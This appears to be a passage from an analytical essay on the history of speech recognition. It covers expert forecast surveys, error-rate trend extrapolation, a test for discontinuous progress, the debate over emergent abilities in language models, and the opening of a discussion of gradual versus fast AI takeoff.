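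The error rate that people will accept also depends on how they use the transcript. Cornell and colleagues had language models summarize meetings from transcripts of varying quality. Some transcripts with error rates above 50% led to summaries roughly as good as those from the best transcripts, which had error rates of about 11%, because the language model could infer what the speakers had probably said. But when someone dictates an account number, the rest of the sentence seldom reveals a missing digit.

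## What speech researchers forecast, and what happened

Speech recognition has an unusually good record of what its researchers expected. Every six years since 1997, attendees at a workshop of the engineering association IEEE have estimated when various things would happen, such as machines transcribing as accurately as people. Their answers span the plateau, the arrival of deep networks and the claims of human parity.

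### The workshop surveys

Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, ran the first survey and has repeated it since, later with Ricard Marxer. Respondents read a list of statements and write down the year in which each will come true, or "never". They may also give a year in the past. Twelve statements have appeared every time, and additions brought the total to thirty by 2015. The combined results come from Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*:

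| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year, twelve repeated statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Median distance from the survey, in years | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Share of "never" answers | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| *Median year for single statements:* | | | | | |
| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
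| Television captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Machines transcribe courts and parliaments | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Booking flights by voice over the telephone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Most recognizers have abandoned HMMs | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
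| Most recognizers have abandoned n-grams | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |

*Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that just under half of the attendees answered in 1997 and 2003. The 1997 answers were so negative that the workshop agreed not to publish them, in case they put off funding agencies. Only 21 people answered in 2021, so small changes since 2015 mean little. Respondents also tended to choose round numbers. The first four surveys all have a peak at 2050, and in the first two the most common answers were about ten years ahead. One person in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

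The type of average matters a lot here. Moore's 2005 paper used means and found the second survey neither more nor less optimistic than the first, with mean years of 2056 and 2055. But a few answers such as 5001 or 10,000 can dominate a mean. For human-level accuracy, the mean moved seven years earlier between 1997 and 2003, from 2046 to 2039, while the median moved ten years later.

### Did the expected dates recede?

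The expected dates began to recede before the plateau and kept receding during it. The overall median moved 18 years later between 1997 and 2009, a span of only 12 years. Part of that shift comes from the growing share of "never" answers, which push the median later.

The difference between the two periods is clearer in the individual statements. Ten of the twelve have a median date in every survey. For the other two, that speech research will no longer be needed and that people will buy keyboards to rest their voices, most respondents answered "never" until 2021. Between 1997 and 2003, the expected wait grew for two of the ten statements and shrank for seven. Between 2003 and 2009, it grew for six and shrank for four. Researchers became more pessimistic during the plateau, but all six of those statements are about applications, such as captions and voice control in cars. The expected wait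 for human-level accuracy hardly changed, from 27 years in 2003 to 26 in 2009.

Some of this pessimism was about customers, and it was justified. By 2015, 41% of respondents thought that voice would never be the normal way to book a flight by telephone, and several explained that websites were better for this. In 2009, the median forecast was that more than half of new PCs would have dictation by 2015, although Windows Vista had included speech recognition since January 2007, according to Moore's timeline in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Respondents were apparently judging whether people would use dictation, so a late date for a product is weak evidence that they expected slow technical progress.

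### Before and after deep networks

The 2009 survey was the most pessimistic of the five, even though error rates were about to fall. The Toronto group began its TIMIT experiments that year, and Microsoft's Switchboard result came two years later. Respondents predicted the longest overall wait, answered "never" most often and gave the latest date for human-level accuracy. Their optimism did not correlate with their years in the field.

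Between 2003 and 2009, respondents became somewhat more likely to expect the standard methods to be replaced, though not for decades. The share who thought that most recognizers would never abandon HMMs fell from 41% to 29%, and the median predicted date for abandoning them moved seven years earlier. For n-grams, the median date moved 55 years earlier. The survey did not ask about Gaussian mixtures, so anyone who foresaw the neural networks of 2011 had no way to record that prediction.

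In 2015 the overall median forecast moved closer for the first time, as Moore and Marxer (2016) report in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*. Of the ten dated statements, only the two that compare machines with people got an earlier year than in 2009. These were human-level accuracy and the ten-minute telephone chat. The share of respondents answering "never" for the chat fell from 36% to 5%. Moore and Marxer suggest that deep learning and Apple's launch of Siri had raised confidence. But half as many people answered as in 2009, despite record attendance at the workshop, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of the change.

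The 2015 respondents still didn't expect human-level accuracy until 2030, but Microsoft announced it for Switchboard in 2016. The closest median forecast was 2020, made in 1997, when the best systems got more than a third of the words wrong on telephone calls. Its closeness was probably luck, since 2020, like 2030, is a round number.

In 2021, five years after Microsoft's announcement, the median forecast was still 2030. Respondents evidently had in mind ordinary recordings with accents, noise and several voices, and for those 2030 may turn out to be about right. The statement doesn't specify a test, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which test one chooses. The 2015 median forecasts about methods are easier to defend. Respondents expected deep networks to replace all the major components by 2022 and most recognizers to stop using HMMs by 2025, and end-to-end networks became the main approach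 in leading systems at about that time.

### Extrapolating the trend

In May 2015, Saon and colleagues ended their paper on IBM's 8.0% system with a forecast. Extrapolating from historical trends, they expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard "within the next decade". They put the human error rate at about 4% and listed earlier milestones of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. The paper gives no calculation, but one is easy to reconstruct. If the error rate falls by a constant share r each year, the time it takes to get from E to a target T is

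t = ln(E / T) / −ln(1 − r)

From 1995 to 2015 the listed error rates fell by about 8% a year. At that pace, going from 8.0% to 4% would take 8.3 years, until 2023. Across the milestones since 2000, the error rate fell by just under 6% a year, which would put the date at 2027. The forecast of "within the next decade" fits the longer trend and is slightly optimistic for the shorter one.

Microsoft announced parity 17 months later, and by early 2017 IBM's system was within half a percentage point of its best human transcriber. Progress had sped up, with the record error rate falling by about 18% a year between May 2015 and August 2017. But the target had also become easier, because new measurements put human error at 5.1% to 5.9% instead of the original 4%. IBM's 2021 system, at 4.3%, still fell slightly short of that original figure. IBM had also expected to need several orders of magnitude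 more training data, but both companies reached their 2016 and 2017 results with the same 2,000 hours of speech.

Another trend forecast was much less accurate. The language researcher Kenneth Church wrote in *Can We Use the Past to Predict the Future?* (2004) that speech recognition error rates were falling tenfold per decade, or about 21% a year. At that pace, IBM's error rate on the 2004 evaluation would have fallen from 15.2% to 1.5% by 2014, but its 2017 system still had 7.7% on the same recordings. Church also considered a cycle in which researchers would go back to using explicit knowledge of language in the 2010s, after a period of learning from data. Instead, they relied even more on learning from data.

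Such trends can overstate general progress, because recognizers can improve faster on a single task than they do overall. Moore's website describes a measure meant to account for this, the amount of noise at which a human listener would make as many errors as the machine. He estimates that recognizers improve by 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but only 0.2 decibels a year overall.

### Forecasts from insiders and enthusiasts

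Moore's timeline also records the views of individual researchers. In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, expected parity within three years, but said that understanding was "a different story". Microsoft announced parity nine months later. Huang knew what Microsoft's laboratory was working on, but Microsoft also decided when it had reached parity. Inside knowledge did not always help researchers predict progress. In July 2015 Li Deng, another leading Microsoft researcher, said that "all the low-hanging fruit" in deep learning had been taken, but the lowest error rate on Switchboard fell by 36% over about the next two years.

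The journalist Jack Clark argued by analogy in *speech recognition is about to get frighteningly good* (2014) that speech recognition was about to evolve as other software already had. He correctly predicted improvement, but did not forecast a specific error rate.

Forecasts of how people would use speech recognition were inaccurate. In 2008 Bill Gates expected more internet searches by voice than by typing within five years, but this did not happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking and commonly use telephones that translate. The workshop's respondents were far more sceptical. In 2003 their median forecasts were 2100 for most text being created by speech and 2030 for telephones that let two people talk without a common language. They were right to doubt the prediction about text, but Microsoft launched Skype Translator for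 a limited set of languages in December 2014, five years after Kurzweil's date and about fifteen before theirs.

### Arguments about what the methods lacked

Some forecasters looked for a missing ingredient instead of a date. Pierce in 1969 and Fortner in 2010 both thought that recognizers would need something like human understanding, and both were wrong about that. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, made an argument that others could check with numbers. In published experiments on news broadcasts, WER fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours of training speech:

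WER ≈ a − b × log₁₀(hours)

In one series, WER fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140, so each tenfold increase cut WER by about 4.3 percentage points. At that rate, reaching zero would take almost five more tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours. The most favorable series gave 600,000 hours. Moore estimated that a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech, and that a recognizer trained on that much would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. He concluded that more data would not be enough, and that the field needed methods that reduced errors faster as data increased.

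The error rate cannot keep falling in a straight line, because it would eventually drop below zero, and a curve that flattens would require even more speech. Moore's conclusion has held up well, since better methods cut the Switchboard error rate by more than two thirds between 2011 and 2021 with no new recordings. But Moore named neither a method nor a date, so a reader who accepted the argument in 2003 could not have known whether to wait two years or thirty.

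In the mid-1990s Jelinek made an equally well-informed argument for the opposite view. He compared HMMs to the wheel and thought it "quite probable" that they were perfect for their task. He thought their real weakness was that nobody knew how to learn their structure from data.

### Hannun's forecasts for 2030

Awni Hannun, who had listed the field's unsolved problems in 2017, published forecasts in August 2021 in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021). With four years left, some of them can be scored provisionally:

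| Forecast for 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on unlabeled data is pervasive in speech recognition | Partly right. Pretraining is routine, but Whisper learned from transcribed audio, and some leading systems reuse models trained on text |
| Most recognition happens on the user's device | Open. Accurate recognizers run on phones and laptops, but their share of use is unclear |
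| Researchers stop publishing small WER gains on benchmarks | Wrong so far. The old tests have faded, but developers still compete on the Open ASR Leaderboard |
| Recognizers pass on a graph of possible transcripts instead of one text | Wrong so far for the leading systems, which write plain text |
| Models are deeply personalized to each user | Open, with little sign of it in the main rankings |
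| Machines do 99% of transcription | Open |
| Voice assistants improve only incrementally | Wrong |

Hannun relied mostly on arguments about what users needed and what existing systems lacked. Recognition on the device is more private, works without a connection and can respond without a noticeable delay. Personalization had cut errors by 64% for people with speech disorders. Hannun also had direct evidence for pretraining from interviews with more than a hundred job candidates, many of whom were already building language products on pretrained models.

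Hannun wrote that the main obstacle for assistants was no longer speech recognition but understanding language, including keeping up a conversation and answering questions on many subjects. He considered these problems as hard as AI in general and expected only incremental progress on them by 2030. Large language models brought far more progress within a few years. Like Moore in 2003, Hannun identified the obstacle correctly, but his argument gave little basis for predicting how long it would last.

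Language models also removed much of the need for graphs of possible transcripts. Hannun wanted recognizers to pass on their uncertainty in these graphs so that the next program could work out what the speaker meant. Language models can often work out the meaning from a single faulty transcript, as the experiments with meeting summaries showed.

### Which forecasts did best

If Microsoft's announcement of October 2016 counts as the arrival of human-level accuracy, Huang's and IBM's forecasts were the most accurate, and the survey medians from 2003 onward were 14 to 19 years too late. But Huang and IBM made their forecasts after deep networks had greatly reduced the error rate. The fairest comparison is between IBM's forecast and the survey of the same year, and IBM's forecast, which followed the trend, was more accurate than the experts' judgment.

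Extrapolating a trend would also have worked better than asking the experts in 2009. The error rates on IBM's list fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004, or about 11% a year, and at that rate they would reach 4% in 2016. A more cautious forecaster might have assumed no progress in the next five years, since they brought no new record. That lowers the average decline to about 7% a year and moves the date to 2027, still eight years before the survey's median. The trend's success was partly luck, because the milestones come from different recordings and overstate the early progress. Church's trend, which was steeper, failed badly.

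The trend in error rates didn't show what would cause the improvement, and IBM guessed the cause wrong even when it chose a safe date. Moore's argument about training data was a better guide to the cause. The survey respondents were most accurate about changes of method that were already under way, and their doubts that voice would replace typing were sounder than Gates's or Kurzweil's confidence that it would.

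These forecasts are too few to rank the approaches in general, and they all come from one field. They are also a biased sample, since Moore's timeline deliberately collects "infamous quotations and notable predictions". In another period, the typical error can even be in the opposite direction. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders expected machines with general human abilities within a few decades. A forecaster who had learned from that period to push expert dates later would have made the transcription forecasts in the 2003 and 2009 speech surveys even less accurate.

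## Was there a discontinuity? The error rates put to the test

No single advance in speech recognition between 1995 and 2017 cut the word error rate by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier pace would have, unless one assumes that the field had nearly stopped improving beforehand. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses ten years as its threshold when it looks for discontinuities in the history of technology. Error rates did fall about three times as fast from 2011 to 2017 as from 2000 to 2004, but in a series of moderate steps.

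### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The group converts each advance into years of progress at the earlier pace and subtracts the years that actually passed:

discontinuity = (progress since the last data point / earlier progress per year) − years since the last data point

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device raises it to 800. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group records discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of a hundred years or more "large".

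Three of the group's rules matter for speech recognition. First, the researchers subtract the expected progress, so catching up late does not count. A field that stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. Second, they exclude a data point if they suspect that earlier data is missing, because almost any result looks sudden after a gap in the records. Third, they call a discontinuity "robust" only if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure surprising.

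*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across 37 technological trends, ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century of progress. These included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. But the researchers looked for trends that people suspected had jumped, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) treats such figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

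Two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend was in image recognition. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling photographs, mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least 25%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was a jump of three years if the earlier trend is a straight line, four years if it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and six years if the reciprocal of the error rate is used. The contest had run only twice before, so the earlier trend is little more than a guess.

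AlexNet is a good comparison for speech because it came a year after Microsoft's Switchboard network and also cut errors by about a third. However, AlexNet beat the best previous system in an open contest, while Microsoft's figure comes from a matched comparison. If AlexNet did not pass the threshold for a discontinuity, the speech result could pass it only if speech error rates had been falling unusually slowly before then.

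### The 2011 network, converted into years

On a logarithmic scale, the error rate on telephone conversations fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 (43% to 19.3%), 6% a year from 2000 to 2004 (to 15.2%), and 17% a year from 2011 to 2017 (16.1% to 5.1%). Microsoft's network of 2011 had a WER of 16.1%, compared with 23.6% for a GMM system trained on the same speech. At the 2000–2004 rate, which is 5.8% before rounding, this gain is worth

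ln(23.6 / 16.1) / −ln(1 − 0.058) = 0.382 / 0.060 = 6.4 years

At the faster rate of 1995–2000, the network's advantage equals 2.4 years of progress. Microsoft tested the two systems at the same time, so there are no elapsed years to subtract. Compared with Microsoft's best GMM system, which had an error rate of 17.1%, the network's advantage equals about one year of progress at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

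AI Impacts would normally compare the network with the previous record, which gives an even smaller result. Cambridge had reached a 19.3% error rate on the same test set in 2000. At the 2000–2004 rate of progress, the fall from there to the network's 16.1% would have taken about three years. It took eleven, so the network arrived roughly eight years behind the trend. On the RT03S calls, the network had a higher error rate than IBM's 2004 system, so there is no improvement to convert into years of progress.

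A later matched pair gives almost the same result as Microsoft's. *Deep Speech* (2014) lists two systems from Veselý's group, a GMM with a WER of 18.6% and a deep network with 12.6%. The reduction is again 32%, equal to 6.5 years of progress at the slower rate. Unlike Microsoft's network, this one had been further trained on whole sentences. Its 12.6% was also a record, though it came two years after the 2011 result.

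### How much the answer depends on the earlier trend

These conversions mix test sets and amounts of training data, and the earlier rate is the weakest number in them. Other reasonable choices give quite different results:

| Earlier rate taken from | Fall per year | Gain over matched GMM (23.6% to 16.1%) | Gain over best GMM (17.1% to 16.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000, published figures (43% to 19.3%) | 15% | 2.4 years | 0.4 years |
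| 1995–2000, allowing for an easier test in 2000 (43% to 32.5%) | 5% | 6.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2004, published figures (19.3% to 15.2%) | 6% | 6.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 2003–2004, same recordings (20.4% to 16.1%) | 15% | 2.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 2000–2011, Hub5'00 only (19.3% to 17.1%) | 1% | 35 years | 5.5 years |
| No progress at all | 0% | No limit | No limit |

The published figures for 1995–2000 probably overstate the pace of improvement, because the calls in the 2000 test were easier. The starting point is uncertain too. *Learning string edit distance* puts the error rate on Switchboard at above 45% in the summer of 1996, a year after the best system had reached 43%. If the rate fell from 45% to 19.3% in under four years, it fell by about 20% a year, and Microsoft's matched gain would equal only 1.7 years of progress at that pace.

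The 2000–2004 rate may overstate progress. The 2003 and 2004 evaluations used different calls and newer scoring rules, and Faria and colleagues say the way those rules treat sounds such as "uh-huh" generally improves scores. For one modern commercial system, the 2004 rules lowered the measured error by about 0.7 points. If they did the same for IBM's 2004 result, the true yearly fall was under 5%, and the matched gain equals about eight years of progress at that rate.

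The matched gain equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate only if that rate was below 3.8% a year. For the advantage over Microsoft's best GMM system, the rate would have to be below 0.6%. The 1% rate in the table meets the first condition, but it comes from joining two Hub5'00 results eleven years apart and ignoring everything between them, including IBM's 2004 system. AI Impacts excludes gaps of this kind.

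If the earlier rate of progress is zero, the formula divides by zero, and any improvement counts as an infinite discontinuity. Someone who believes that speech recognition stood still in the 2000s will therefore find a huge jump in 2011, but they would have found the same jump if the new network had been only 1% better. The jump is huge because of the assumed plateau, and the evidence for a complete plateau on comparable calls is poor.

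### Three scales, three histories

The choice of scale also matters. The table below shows progress in percentage points, as a share of the remaining errors, and in words spoken per error (the reciprocal of WER). Words per error rose from 2.3 in 1995 to 5.2 in 2000 and 19.6 in 2017.

| Period | Points per year | Share of errors per year | Gain in words per error, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 4.7 | 15% | 0.57 |
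| 2000–2004 | 1.0 | 6% | 0.35 |
| 2011–2017 | 1.8 | 17% | 2.2 |

Three arithmetically correct ways of measuring progress give different results. In percentage points, the late 1990s were by far the fastest period, and progress with deep networks was less than half as fast. On the logarithmic scale, the two periods were about equally fast. Measured in words per error, progress in the deep-network years was almost four times as fast as in the late 1990s.

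The choice of scale matters less for the single step of 2011. The matched gain equals 7.3 years of progress at the 2000–2004 pace when measured in percentage points, 6.4 years on the logarithmic scale and 5.6 years in words per error. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures for image recognition because it expects cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The same reasoning applies to speech, at least until mistakes in the reference transcript account for a large share of the measured errors.

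### A jump or a change of rate

The larger improvement came after 2011. The next table converts each record on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00 into years, using the slow 2000–2004 rate throughout, which makes every step look as large as it reasonably can:

| Record | WER | Worth at the 2000–2004 rate | Years since last result | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselý's group, 2013 | 16.1% to 12.6% | 4.1 years | 2 | 2.1 years |
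| IBM, 2014 | 12.6% to 10.4% | 3.2 years | 1 | 2.2 years |
| IBM, 2015 | 10.4% to 8.0% | 4.4 years | 1 | 3.4 years |
| IBM, April 2016 | 8.0% to 6.6% | 3.2 years | 0.9 | 2.3 years |
| Microsoft, September and October 2016 | 6.6% to 5.8% | 2.2 years | 0.5 | 1.7 years |
| IBM, early 2017 | 5.8% to 5.5% | 0.9 years | 0.4 | 0.5 years |
| Microsoft, August 2017 | 5.5% to 5.1% | 1.3 years | 0.4 | 0.8 years |

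The largest step is equal to 3.4 years of progress, about the size of AlexNet's. Together, the steps put the field 13 years ahead of a trend line drawn from 2011. A single jump of 13 years would pass the threshold, but this one was spread over six years and several laboratories. AI Impacts treats a faster pace as the new trend once it has lasted for a few data points, so its usual method would make the later steps even smaller.

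Most of what looks like acceleration after 2011 is recovery from the slow years before it. IBM's error rate fell from 15.2% in 2004 to 8.0% in 2015, an average of about 6% a year, the same rate as from 2000 to 2004. Extending the 2000–2004 line gives 7.9% for 2015 and 7.0% for 2017. The record in 2017 was 5.1%, about five years ahead of the line. Even if the error rate had stayed at 15.2% for thirteen years and then fallen to 5.1% in one day in 2017, the discontinuity would have been only five years.

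This calculation still joins different test sets, but IBM's results on fixed recordings support it. Between 2004 and 2017, IBM's error rate fell by about 5% a year on both RT03S and the 2004 evaluation. If the best error rate on RT03S really did not improve until 2011, it then fell by 11% a year, somewhat slower than the 17% on Hub5'00. The best error rate on RT03S had already fallen by about 15% a year between the 2003 and 2004 evaluations, in the middle of the supposed plateau, so the deep-network years stand out more for how long rapid progress lasted than for its speed.

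The faster progress did not last. From 2017 to 2021, the record error rate on the Switchboard part fell by 4% a year. Faria and colleagues' results suggest subtracting two percentage points from the error rates to account for scoring errors. This raises the annual decline to about 7%, but it also raises the decline for 2011–2017 from 17% to 22%. On the four other telephone tests for which IBM reported results in both 2017 and 2021, its error rate fell by between 5% and 10% a year. So progress sped up for about six years and then slowed most of the way back to its earlier rate, at least on these tests. The slower rate can't be assumed to hold for speech recognition as a whole, because after 2017 most of the effort went into recognizers for more varied speech.

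Speech recognition would be unusual in AI Impacts' collection because its rate of progress changed sharply without a discontinuity. Grace counts 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace's account of Atlantic crossings suggests why speech was different. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record, because they could not cross the ocean until they were able to fly about 1,600 miles in one hop. When they could, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so the record jumped. Neural networks faced no similar barrier to entering the speech tests. They were behind GMMs on telephone calls in the 1990s, about level with the best of them in 2011 and clearly ahead by 2013. When a faster-improving method gradually overtakes a slower-improving one, the record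 starts to improve faster but does not jump.

### Counting whole sentences

Another way to get a jump is to change what counts as success. Suppose a user needs every word of a sentence to be right. If errors are independent of each other, the chance of a perfect transcript of n words is

P(all correct) = (1 − WER)ⁿ

| System | WER | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system, 1995 | 43% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.001% |
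| Microsoft's matched GMM, 2011 | 23.6% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft's network, 2011 | 16.1% | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| IBM, 2015 | 8.0% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| Microsoft, 2017 | 5.1% | 77% | 59% | 35% |

The 2011 network cut word errors by about a third, but it made perfect transcripts of ten-word sentences two and a half times as common. For twenty-word sentences, machines went from almost never producing a perfect transcript in 2011 to producing one about a third of the time six years later. A chart of that success rate would be flat for decades and then rise sharply, although the word error rate fell in moderate steps.

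This effect can be strong enough to pass AI Impacts' threshold. IBM's 2015 record raised the calculated share of perfect twenty-word sentences from 11% to 19%. Between 2000 and 2004, that share had risen from 1.4% to 3.7%, or about 0.6 points a year. If progress had continued in a straight line, IBM's gain would have taken 13 years. It took one, so the discontinuity is 12 years. By word error rate, the same advance was 3.4 years ahead of the trend. If the sentence trend is instead assumed to grow by a constant percentage each year, the discontinuity shrinks to about one year.

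Real errors cluster in noisy passages and with speakers who are hard to understand, so they are not independent, as the formula assumes. More sentences therefore come out perfect than the formula predicts, and the curve is probably less steep. The sentence score is still a legitimate measure, because someone who dictates messages and has to correct by hand any that contain a wrong word would have noticed a much more sudden improvement than the researchers who followed WER.

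### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers who study language models have argued about the same effect since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. For instance, GPT-3 models' scores on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic stayed close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

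Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the apparent emergence of abilities to the scoring. A language model writes its answer in pieces called tokens. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability about pᴸ, the same formula as for whole sentences. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to get the correct answer, and the improvement became smooth. (WER is also based on an edit distance, counted in words.) They then generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were sometimes right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing.

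Three-digit addition is a well-known example of how much this can explain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If a model gets each of three digits right independently, those figures imply accuracy per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. The last two models also differ in size much more than the first two, so the gains should be compared per tenfold increase in size. On that basis, accuracy on whole answers rose by 21 percentage points between the first two models and 64 between the last two. Accuracy per digit rose by 64 points and then 44, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

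One objection is that the smooth scores measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that edit distance is only weakly related to exact match on a word-unscrambling task. People probably care about exact match, and a smooth forecast of edit distance is little help in predicting it. This is a good objection to using edit distance for forecasts, but it does not show that anything sudden happened inside the model.

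The other objection is that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. Wei and colleagues had already called all-or-nothing scoring at best a partial explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, since the grade changes from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most probable. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on such tests disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves.

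Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, got a different result with the same score. They compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On two collections of exam questions, models of all sizes scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The turning point remained when the researchers scored the probability of the correct answer or used the Brier score. Past that point, accuracy rose gradually as the loss fell further. In the terms used for speech, this is a change of rate and not a jump, but a forecaster who had only the flat part of the curve would still have failed to predict it.

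More recent experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, so a chart with one model per size can show a sudden jump or a gentle slope by chance. In a further experiment with exam questions, results formed similar clusters under a continuous score. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a model's training text and found sharp transitions in how well it learned them, even when measured by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. However, Sun and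 Wang (2025) analyzed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them, and that nobody yet knows which changes in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell treat that as the main question in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). As Berti and colleagues summarize their view, an accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot settle whether an ability is emergent without evidence of a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behavior.

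For forecasting, a less demanding test is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a claim of emergence stronger if it survives changes of metric, test items and prompt, and if researchers can identify the mechanism. We can apply the first two checks to the speech record. The only jump of more than ten years that does not depend on a nearly flat earlier trend comes from scoring long sentences as all or nothing, and it disappears under WER. Compared with 2000–2004, progress after 2011 is faster on the logarithmic scale, in percentage points and in words per error. If the RT03S record did not change from 2004 to 2011, the speedup also appears there, though progress after 2011 is then 11% a year instead of 17%.

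## What the case implies for forecasting other AI capabilities

Progress in speech recognition sped up after 2011, but without a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. People have long argued about whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly, and part of that argument is how far this pattern applies to other AI capabilities.

### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

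Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson expected AI to change the economy over decades, as industrial machinery had. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years once researchers built human-like AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds".

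Christiano's main forecast is that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that if someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and that one would already have been useful. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

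He also thinks a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In a large field, people notice the new method and invest in it well before it takes the lead, so a forecaster can track the performance of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. In a small field, nobody may pay attention until that has already happened.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that every advance has precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the effect. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained little that was new, but it still broke the trend in Go. AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods. On this view, a forecaster can't tell from the trend on a chart when a better method will arrive or what it will make possible.

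Yudkowsky's other main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain that humans have but almost none of the technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to invent things. AI companies do select for usefulness, and he expects steady progress on whatever people are trying to improve.

Speech recognition is a test case for the claims about ordinary technology that both men rely on, but it can't settle what will happen to the world economy or how a machine smarter than people would behave.

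### How each view fits the speech record

Neural networks followed the path Christiano describes, starting behind Gaussian mixtures and gradually overtaking them. But investment in neural networks came late. Few laboratories built full neural recognizers for telephone speech between the late 1990s and 2009, and most networks in use only supplied extra features to Gaussian mixtures. A forecaster who wanted to compare the two methods' progress over those years would have found a curve only for Gaussian mixtures.

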